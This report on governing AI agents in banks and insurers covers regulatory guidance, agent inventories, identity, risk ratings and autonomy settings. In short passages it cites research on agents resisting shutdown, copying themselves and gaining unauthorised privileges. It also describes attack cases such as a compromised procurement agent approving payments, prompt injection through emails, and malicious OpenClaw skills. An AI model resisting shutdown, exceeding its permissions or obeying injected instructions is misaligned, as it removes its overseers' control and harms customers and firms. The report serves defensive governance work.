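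The American position is more confusing. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

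The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes AI agents from its scope, but two footnotes make clear that they are still subject to supervision. One leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems, using its own risk management practices. The other preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

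A bank could also choose to apply the guidance's idea of "effective challenge" to agents. This means review by experts who understand the system, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. A reviewer who can comment on an agent's permissions but cannot get any of them removed would not qualify.

Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to the systems left out in April. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for AI. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight, supplier risk, testing and internal audit.

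The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners look more at the possible consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it than at technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC also says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and that banks do not need a separate risk appetite for it.

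The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is still worth reading because it gives banks a good idea of what an examiner may ask.

The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations.

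Others want supervisors to go further. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally but cannot bind them, called in June for tighter controls on agents and warned that the risks can "materialise at great speed" (quoted in The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). In the United States, state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). A multinational bank should probably plan for the stricter regime, since recording an agent's actions from the start is cheaper than reconstructing them later.

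### Guidance from national cyber agencies

National cyber agencies have issued non-binding joint guidance on adopting agents. An earlier guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), gives a fair idea of what their security specialists look for. US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It recommends inspecting a model before moving it into the main network, restricting access to it, logging its activity and bringing in outside experts to test it.

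Each of those steps produces something a reviewer can check, such as an access list or a test report. An agent has access of its own, so the insurer should also be able to show which systems its claims agent can reach and whose credentials it uses. The cyber agencies will not fine a company for ignoring this advice, but after a breach a regulator or court may well ask why the company did not follow it.

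### What a certificate or standard can prove

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most likely to give a company a certificate it can show customers. The certificate means that an outside auditor found a working AI management system within a stated scope. The auditor looks for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and regular management reviews. The auditor also checks a sample of records to see whether staff put these into practice.

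The certificate does not certify that any agent is safe; product certification comes closer to that aim. The insurer could hold a valid certificate on the day its claims agent deleted the files. At the next audit, it would have to show how it had recorded the failure, found the cause and corrected it. That is useful discipline, but it comes after the loss.

A supplier's certificate may cover only one product or office and leave out the agent being sold, so buyers should read its scope before relying on it. They can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

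The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no certificate, so an organisation that says it follows the framework is making its own declaration. Its four functions are still a practical way to organise the evidence. Under "map", the insurer would describe what the claims agent is for, what it can delete and whose records it could affect. Under "measure", it would test how often the agent gets a date wrong. Under "manage", it would decide what to do about the errors, for example by removing the permission to delete. "Govern" applies to the other three functions and covers who makes these decisions and under what policy.

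NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes as concerned with identity, authorisation and protocols. Identity matters for evidence because if an agent deletes files under an employee's login, the log will show that the employee deleted them. The initiative is a programme of work, not a finished standard, so no organisation can yet claim to comply with it.

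The profile by Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fills part of the gap in the meantime. It keeps NIST's four functions and applies them to risks that matter more once a system can act, such as an agent gaining privileges nobody granted it or resisting shutdown. It also calls for assessing the whole system, including tools and permissions. NIST did not produce the profile, and following it gives no legal protection, but an organisation can use it to decide what to record.

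### The evidence most of them want

The documents differ in force and vocabulary, but an organisation can satisfy much of what they ask with one set of records.

| Evidence | What a reviewer should be able to see | Where it features |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each agent in use, with its purpose and permissions | MAS draft, NIST framework |
| Risk assessment | Why the organisation accepted this use, and when it last checked | MAS draft, ISO/IEC 42001, EU AI Act for some deployers |
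| Named owner | The person who answers for the agent | MAS guidelines, OCC framework, NIST framework |
| Human oversight | Who can intervene, with what training and authority | EU AI Act, MAS draft, OCC framework |
| Logs | What the agent did, when, and on whose authority | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, whom the organisation told and what it changed | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework |

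A bank can reuse its records about an agent across regulators more easily than its risk ratings, because regulators judge risk differently. The EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, the OCC emphasises consequences over sophistication, and the MAS draft counts complexity as one dimension of risk. A simple agent that moves money between a bank's own accounts could fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, concern an OCC examiner and score low on complexity in Singapore. A bank that operates in all three places should record the facts about each agent once and derive a separate rating for each regulator.

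The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but data protection law discourages keeping any personal data in them for longer than necessary. The claims agent's log might contain the names and medical details of customers whose files the agent deleted. The insurer could record each action and the rule behind it, and leave out the contents of the file.

Even with better paperwork, a larger gap would remain. Koch and Wellbrock reviewed 24 research papers, standards and official documents and concluded that governance frameworks define what should be allowed, but not where in a running system to block a forbidden action or how to prove afterwards that the block worked. They chose the sources by hand and ran no new experiments, but their conclusion is easy to confirm from the documents above. For example, the AI Act requires competent human oversight but does not specify at which step the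 agent should stop and wait.

Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for deciding how to enforce a rule. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task's purpose? Can someone reconstruct the evidence later? If the first three answers are yes, the rule is a candidate for automatic enforcement while the agent runs. If any of them is no but the evidence can be reconstructed, auditors can check compliance afterwards. Rules that depend on contested values or on context need human judgement.

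For the claims agent, the rule "never delete a file less than seven years after the claim closed" passes the first three questions, so the insurer should enforce it in software. "Do not delete anything a customer might reasonably need" is too vague to enforce that way, so a claims manager would have to decide, and the insurer would have to show that the manager had enough time to decide properly.

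### Are voluntary frameworks performative?

Critics complain that voluntary frameworks let companies look responsible without changing anything. The complaint has some merit, because a company chooses which framework to adopt, decides which agents to include and often assesses itself. A risk committee can approve an excellent oversight policy while the engineers give an agent permission to delete anything. Supervision by regulators can also be weak. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

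The usual reply is that supervisors, buyers and insurers come to rely on these frameworks, so ignoring them becomes expensive. The evidence for this is strongest for supervisors. The OCC and the state agencies have given their examiners specific things to ask about, and a bank that already keeps an inventory and tests its controls will find those questions easier to answer. MAS took part in the industry toolkit in March and issued its own expectations seven months later. Singaporean insurers now have a deadline for much of the work in the toolkit, even if they had treated it as optional.

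Financial firms also have good reason to demand test results and incident reports in their contracts with AI suppliers, because MAS holds the firms accountable for AI from outside suppliers. These demands can reach software companies that no financial regulator supervises. It is much less clear how often buyers reject a supplier over weak evidence, and a purchasing department may accept ISO/IEC 42001 certification without checking further.

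The evidence on insurers is the weakest. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The growth looks dramatic partly because there were few generative AI products to sue over in 2021. These findings give insurers a reason to ask about controls, but they do not show that certified companies pay lower premiums.

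On balance, the reply holds for banks and other closely supervised firms. It is less convincing for a retailer or manufacturer whose agents fall outside the high-risk rules and whose customers never ask. Reliance can also make the problem worse, because a company that expects a reviewer to read only its policies has little reason to improve anything else. Reviewers can change that by asking for a demonstration. For example, an examiner could pick a file the claims agent deleted last month and ask the insurer to show who authorised the deletion, which rule the agent applied and how staff would recover the file.

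## Finding every agent in use, including those from suppliers

An assessment that covers only the agents teams have declared will probably miss some of the riskiest, because a team that reports an agent has usually given some thought to its owner and permissions. Suppose the insurer declares its claims agent and controls it well, but a clerk in the same department runs an undeclared, home-made agent with the same access to customer files. The insurer's risk register would show no problem, even though the clerk's agent could delete several thousand records.

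Organisations can start by asking staff what they use, but the answers will be incomplete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. Other employees may not realise that a new feature in their software counts as an agent.

### How agents multiply

Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, names five patterns of agent sprawl, and all of them could occur at the insurer.

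- **Functional duplication:** the motor and home departments each build an agent to clear out old files, and the two agents count the seven years differently.
- **Shadow agents:** the clerk's home-made agent runs without anyone's approval.
- **Orphaned agents:** an agent keeps running after the person who built it has left.
- **Permission creep:** engineers let the claims agent read payment records for a one-week project and never withdraw the access.
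- **Unmonitored delegation chains:** one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, and nobody follows the work to the end.

Acharya also ran 750 simulations, in which organisations at the top two levels of governance had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the bottom. This percentage depends on the modeller's assumptions, so the list of patterns is more useful.

The patterns can make each other worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments with the agent's privileges.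 The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also make unapproved software grow much faster, because an agent can write scripts and set up automations that are themselves unapproved. Some of those creations are agents too. Their model is a single equation:

next month's stock = (1 − δ + σφ) × this month's stock + ρA

Each month the organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved tools. Each of the A employees who use unapproved agents adds ρ tools. A share φ of the unapproved tools are themselves agents, and each of these creates σ new tools a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially.

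In one illustration, where σφ is 0.10, an organisation that retires 5% of its unapproved tools a month sees their number keep growing. One that retires 15% ends up with about ten per employee, still ten times the level without agents. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model works, and they know of no measurement of σ. Whatever its value, staff cannot deliberately retire an agent they have not found.

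### Where to look

Each place to search has a blind spot, so the insurer needs to combine several.

| Where to look | What staff can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity systems | Accounts that belong to software, and access that employees have granted to outside apps | Agents that run under an employee's own login |
| API keys and model bills | Programs that call a language model through a company account | Keys that employees pay for themselves |
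| Expense records | Subscriptions to AI tools | Free tools, and agents bundled with other software |
| Suppliers' release notes and settings | Agent features in software the company already uses | Features that a supplier describes vaguely |
| Employees' computers | Installed agents, scripts, and files that connect agents to tools | Agents in a supplier's cloud or on personal devices |

Employees' computers are probably the hardest place to search. A software inventory lists installed products, but a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. Network logs show an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and an agent that uses a model running on the laptop may make no outside connection.

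Searching for agent-like behaviour can mistakenly identify ordinary developer tools as agents, because many of them also keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands, as agents typically do. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves exactly like an agent but contacts a service that isn't AI. Their open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service a program contacts, what is installed and how the user has configured it.

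Agent Detector was tested five times on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads. Two simpler rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every ordinary workload that resembled an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found every agent in most of the runs. However, a single scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans would catch such an agent about 96% of the time. The tool also missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux environment on the same machine, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a laptop has no agents.

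When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to see. For the same reason, an organisation building its first inventory could give staff a few weeks to declare their agents without penalty.

### What to record, and who keeps it current

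Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. The practitioners agreed almost unanimously that an inventory of agents has to come first. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, but it is hard to see how a company could govern agents without a list of them.

The practitioners also wanted an "agent card" for each agent, with details such as its owner, how autonomous it is and evidence that it has only the access it needs. *AGL-1*, a reference model for AI governance (Sure, 2026), adds the model provider, data sources and approved uses. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) would give every active agent an expiry date. A record for the claims agent could combine these fields.

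| Field | Claims agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | A unique ID that appears in every log entry |
| Owner | The head of claims |
| Purpose | Propose old claim files for deletion |
| Supplier and model | Built in-house, with the name and version of the outside model |
| Tools and data | Reads claim records and proposes deletions, but cannot delete |
| Acts for | Named claims staff, never on its own account |
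| Connections | None to the agent that reads incoming claim documents |
| Rating | Current risk rating and autonomy, with the date of the last review |
| Status | Active until 30 June 2027 unless the owner renews it |

The connections field needs to cover more than an agent's direct connections. One practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that they also wanted to see second- and third-degree connections, so that staff could work out what else would fail if one agent did.

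Sure treats an inventory that depends on surveys as a weak sign of maturity, and one that staff maintain through onboarding and software releases as a strong sign. At the insurer, the platform team could withhold credentials until an agent has a record, and each release could update the list of tools automatically. Elsayed and Jones propose generating much of the card from the agent platforms themselves. Software can copy permissions more reliably than a manager can type them, but it cannot determine whether the insurer still needs the agent, so the owner should confirm that as the expiry date approaches.

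Retiring an agent means revoking its credentials and keeping its logs. Deleting only its inventory record makes matters worse, because the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it. Reid and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which agents copy themselves and survive an attempted shutdown, and their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. A forgotten scheduled task can cause a similar problem.

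Prakash and colleagues propose measuring the median time between retiring an agent and revoking its credentials. The second of their four maturity levels allows 14 days and the highest allows 48 hours. Both limits are based on expert judgement. Even 48 hours is too long for an agent that can delete thousands of files in minutes, so the insurer should revoke that agent's access before closing its record.

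An inventory does little to control what agents do. In Prakash and colleagues' simulations of hospital systems, a registry alone detected 8% of prompt injections, compared with 62% for their full set of controls. That gap mostly reflects their assumption that a registry would catch little besides duplicated and orphaned agents. The assumption is reasonable because a list cannot block a harmful instruction.

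### Agent identity and delegated authority

Staff can match inventory records to log entries only if each agent has its own identity. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track these identities, and that other systems be able to verify them cryptographically. The central system would tie each identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent. If the supervisor is an agent, the chain of supervision should still end with an accountable person or unit. The organisation should also record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user.

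IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This doesn't fully solve the problem of shared agents. A healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that an employee with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague could then get the records through the agent. The same could happen with medical reports at the insurer. To prevent this, the system should allow only what both the agent and the person asking are permitted to do.

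Delegation to sub-agents is harder. Suppose the head of claims asks an agent to review 500 old files, and it creates five sub-agents to help. If all five use the parent's key, each has all of the parent's authority, and nobody can tell from the logs which one made a mistake. If each gets its own identity, the central system has to issue five sets of narrow permissions, record whose request the sub-agents are serving, and withdraw the permissions a few minutes later. It also has to stop all five if the head of claims cancels the request.

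According to IMDA, current systems usually authenticate one individual and grant permissions with a fixed scope, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people or creates other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

Standards for identifying and authorising AI agents are unfinished. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The centre has since published a summary of the responses, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers no finished guide.

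Companies can do a lot before then. NIST observes that many of the problems with agent identity are decades-old problems in identity management. The insurer can already stop agents from sharing permanent keys and remove permissions they no longer use. Until it can track delegation properly, it could also forbid the claims agent from creating sub-agents, or limit those sub-agents to reading files.

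### Agents from suppliers

A supplier can add an agent to software a company already uses, so a routine update may introduce an agent that nobody at the company chose. IMDA notes that outside agents can be hard to observe and control, and that customers may not know what an agent infers from conversations or how the supplier stores the data.

IMDA advises organisations to state in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers what their agents can do. It also suggests requesting narrowly scoped API keys, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access history. The insurer should also require notice before the supplier switches on a new agent or changes the model behind it. If a supplier cannot provide these things, the insurer can choose another supplier, build its own agent or keep sensitive data away from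 the supplier's agent.

The request for logs is the most important of these. A contract may entitle the insurer to compensation after a mistaken deletion, but without logs its staff may not be able to tell which files are missing.

The drugmaker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sets a default limit on supplier agents. In a case study in the IMDA framework, MSD restricts agents embedded in outside software to their supplier's own platform. An agent in a human resources product, for example, could work with records in that product but could not update the finance system. MSD's reasoning is that suppliers test their agents within their own products, while actions across several platforms may not have had the same testing. (MSD also varies its approval process with an agent's level of agency.)

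This is a sensible default for most companies because it does not depend on understanding how each supplier's agent works. However, some of the most useful tasks cross platforms, so the company needs a way to approve exceptions. Containment also does not prevent harm inside the platform. If the insurer kept all its claim files in one supplier's product, an agent confined to that product could still delete every one of them. The case study shows that a large company can adopt such a rule, but it gives no figures on incidents before or after the policy, so we cannot tell how much harm the rule prevents.

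Supplier agents may also use agents and tools from other companies. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they worried about a third party's agent reaching a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. The inventory should therefore list any outside services a supplier's agent can contact, and the contract should require the supplier to report changes.

### Agents that staff install themselves

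IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) shows what can happen when an employee installs an agent without help from the IT department. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, connects to chat services such as Slack and WhatsApp and can work with files on the user's computer. By default it inherits the privileges of the account that installs it, so if a claims handler installed it on a work laptop, it could open every file the handler can.

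Other defaults add to the risk. OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel, and it may send files and emails to an outside model provider without the user realising. It also writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, which could erase the evidence of a mistake.

By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed many of them. Users can also download "skills", files that let the agent do new tasks, from a public marketplace. Researchers had found 824 malicious skills there by mid-February. An organisation that finds OpenClaw on a laptop therefore needs to know who installed it, which version it is and which skills it has.

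IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud instance, away from sensitive data and with accounts created only for the agent, rather than banning it. An intermediary service can hold the real passwords and keys and add them to each request without exposing them to the agent. Staff should save the logs in permanent storage and rebuild the environment from a clean copy if the agent behaves strangely.

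A good response from the insurer would be to disconnect the agent the handler installed, replace any credentials it could read, and ask what the handler wanted it to do. If the need is real, the insurer can set up an approved agent with its own identity and a record in the inventory. If the insurer only removes the agent, the handler may well install something else.

### How errors in the inventory come to light

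The clearest sign of a gap is an agent that appears in the logs but not in the inventory. Staff can find mismatches by regularly checking the logs against the inventory and the inventory against the logs. An agent with no record may be a shadow agent, or one that somebody removed from the inventory but never switched off. A record with no recent log entries may describe an agent that nobody needs, or one that has stopped sending its logs.

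Other mismatches are less obvious. An agent may use a tool that its record does not list, its owner may have left the company, or the monthly model bill may be far higher than the known agents' usage would account for. Comparing the results of different search methods also helps. If expense records and laptop scans each turn up 20 agents, with none in common, there are probably many more that neither method has found.

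Comparing logs won't reveal an unknown agent that uses a known agent's key, because its entries carry the known agent's name. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly notes that the actions of attackers with stolen credentials can look normal to tools that detect unusual behaviour. This is a strong reason to give each agent its own key. Where agents still share a key, staff have to look for activity at odd hours, from unexpected locations or in greater volume than one agent should produce.

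When staff find an unrecorded agent, they should suspend its access unless stopping it would cause more harm, identify who relies on it, and find out why it was missing from the inventory. If the clerk's agent used a key copied from a colleague, for example, recording the agent would still leave the copied key in use. The number of unrecorded agents found may rise in the first few months because staff get better at finding them, so managers should not punish a department for a rising count.

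## Rating each use of an agent and setting its autonomy

Once an agent is in the inventory, someone has to judge how risky its job is and decide how much it may do without asking. Suppose the insurer wants a second agent, to refund premiums to customers who cancel their policies. About 600 times a day, it would read a customer's email, work out what the insurer owes and pay it. Most refunds would be small and routine, but a few could be expensive mistakes, and money is hard to get back once it is paid.

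### Factors that make a use risky

IMDA separates the factors that affect how harmful a failure would be from those that affect how likely it is. The last column applies both sets to the refund agent.

| | Factor | What raises the risk | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Domain and use | Little tolerance for error, or important processes that depend on the agent | Pays out money |
| | Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with a memory that lasts between sessions | Reads policies and bank details |
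| | External systems | Outside services that the agent could leak data to or overload | Sends instructions to a payment provider |
| | Scope of action | Permission to change things as well as read them, or a wide range of tools | Makes payments, but has few other tools |
| | Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo or that create obligations | Cannot easily recover a payment |
| **Likelihood** | Autonomy | Freedom to plan the whole workflow | Follows a set procedure |
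| | Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult judgements | Simple for most cancellations, harder for disputes |
| | Exposure | Contact with untrusted outside content | Reads emails from anyone |
| | Outside operation | A supplier that gives little view of how the agent works | Built in-house |
| | System complexity | Several agents that interact, or feedback loops | Works alone |

External systems count twice because the agent can harm them and they can harm the agent. The refund agent's potential impact is high. Its likelihood of failure is lower, but anyone who can email it can try to plant an instruction.

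IMDA doesn't score or weight these factors, and it doesn't treat the list as complete. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, as with the claims agent's deletion dates, so that the refund agent only has to work out what the customer wants.

Reversibility probably deserves the most attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easily someone could reverse them. The scale starts with reading and analysing, then moves through drafting, internal record-keeping and messages to customers. Moving funds, making regulatory filings, changing access rights and creating further agents are near the top.

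This scale rates an agent only by its actions, so a fully autonomous agent that can only read rates as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The scale leaves out data theft, and a read-only agent could still expose every customer's bank details, so an assessor has to consider separately how sensitive the data is.

### Turning the factors into a rating

A common method is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, but this can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scores only rank things. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two scores has no clear meaning.

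Krisper's example compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which makes 6. The plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which makes 4. The car therefore looks worse, although it leaks about 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper gives the car's total as about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26.)

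The problem is worst when frequent failures are small and rare ones are large. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that tables combining frequency and severity can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The refund agent fits this pattern because it might often overpay someone by a few euros and, once in several years, pay a fraudster a very large sum.

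Multiplying risk scores can also exaggerate the benefit of a control. In *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance multiplies scores for a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius. It presents the fact that small improvements can "materially compress" the total as an advantage. But lowering one score from 3 to 2 always cuts the total by a third, whether the real risk has fallen by 5% or by 90%.

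Multiplying real quantities is fine. If 1% of the 600 daily refunds are wrong, by an average of €40, the insurer loses €240 a day. Krisper would replace scores with estimates like these, expressed as ranges to show the uncertainty. A new agent has no error record, so the first estimates would be guesses, but a few weeks of supervised use would give the insurer good figures for common mistakes. A trial that short is unlikely to show how often rare disasters happen, so the insurer still needs a way to rate them by judgement.

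Clear definitions make such judgements more consistent between departments, though multiplying one score by another still makes no sense. *Recursive Governance* (2026) defines points on a ten-point impact scale for agents. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The business owner sets the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

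Another option is to set separate minimums for impact and likelihood, as Khoo and colleagues do. In their research-agent example, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so prompt injection through a malicious website, which scores 4 and 5, needs treatment. However, a catastrophic failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would be left out because its likelihood is below the minimum. An organisation that uses this method should therefore review every risk with the top impact score, however unlikely it seems.

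### How the TrustX classification assigns a tier

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* produces one tier for the whole use. The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and persistence (how long the agent retains information). The assessor also chooses one of five autonomy levels, which TrustX takes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The user directs every action at L1, shares the work at L2, gives advice when the agent asks for it at L3, approves only certain risky actions at L4, and just watches at L5.

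| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or autonomy is L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The published rules also use the average score to separate low risk from medium, but the average never changes the result. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1, and a single 2 is enough to put the agent in Tier 2. The highest score therefore decides the tier, apart from the extra rules for autonomy. TrustX does this deliberately at the top of the scale, so that an average can't hide a serious risk.

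The drawback is that the tiers do little to separate ordinary uses. TrustX illustrates its method with seven typical agents, and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is in Tier 2, because it keeps information from the session and may have access to confidential code. Four of the seven are in Tier 3, including a decision-support system that takes no action but handles regulated data. An organisation with 300 agents could easily have 200 in the top tier, with no way to tell from the tiers which to examine first.

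The scores also depend on who assigns them, as TrustX acknowledges. TrustX describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but it gives its example of one a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Two people should therefore score each use separately and discuss any dimension on which they differ.

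By the same rubric, the refund agent belongs in Tier 3 because it can make payments. The insurer would have to rate it again if its capabilities, tools or setting changed, for example if it gained access to another database.

### How four companies set autonomy

A rating is useful only if it changes what the agent may do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a model good enough to pay refunds unaided can still be set up to require approval first. The companies in IMDA's case studies set autonomy at different levels of detail. They describe their own practices and give no error rates, so the cases are better evidence that these practices are workable than that they are safe.

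Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, sets autonomy by type of task. Its agent reads every internal IT request. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
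| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The third question is a useful addition to IMDA's factors, since a required review is of little use if nobody has time to do it. The weak point is the judgement that every ticket in the largest group is fully reversible. If the agent grants a password reset to an impostor, Dayos can cancel the reset but can't undo the disclosure of what the impostor has already read. A biweekly audit might also find the mistake several days too late.

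MSD, the drugmaker that confines suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own platforms, rates each agent as a whole. It uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as the agent's permissions, its data and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels are escalated to enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

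This arrangement suits a large company, because most proposals can avoid the slowest review. However, giving the whole agent a single level can hide large differences between its actions. The refund agent would get the same level for a €12 refund as for a €12,000 one.

The Singaporean bank OCBC limits the agent's role instead. Its private banking subsidiary prepares memos that explain where a client's wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports and property documents. Agents now extract the information, draft the memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot make decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the work after the agents assess the documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo.

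Limiting agents to writing drafts suits work that a specialist would have to check anyway. It removes the risk of a wrong action, but the agents still handle very sensitive data, so TrustX would probably put them in Tier 3. A persuasive draft could also lead a reviewer to overlook a missing document.

Tencent sets approvals by type of action in CodeBuddy, the coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, also need approval, but the user's consent lasts for the whole project or for that command. Internet requests need approval too. Rules for each outside tool determine whether CodeBuddy can use it freely, must ask first or cannot use it.

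In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission for a shell command lasts longer than permission to edit a file. This seems odd, but Tencent compensates by monitoring commands for signs of tampering. For example, if an engineer has approved a command that fetches a web page, and a similar one would also write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language so people know what they are approving. Users can relax the defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

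Tencent's approach most closely fits the refund agent, whose risk varies from one action to the next. The insurer could combine it with OCBC's by letting the agent pay routine refunds but only draft responses to disputed ones.

### Deciding which actions need approval

Requiring a person to approve every refund would take 20 hours of staff time a day, at two minutes for each of 600 refunds. That is almost three full-time employees, so the insurer might save very little by having the agent. If staff approve only the riskiest tenth, they have 60 refunds to check, which takes two hours.

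Anthropic makes a similar argument about rules for agents in general. It warns that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from light rules, but the refund arithmetic and the alert fatigue that IMDA warns about both support its point.

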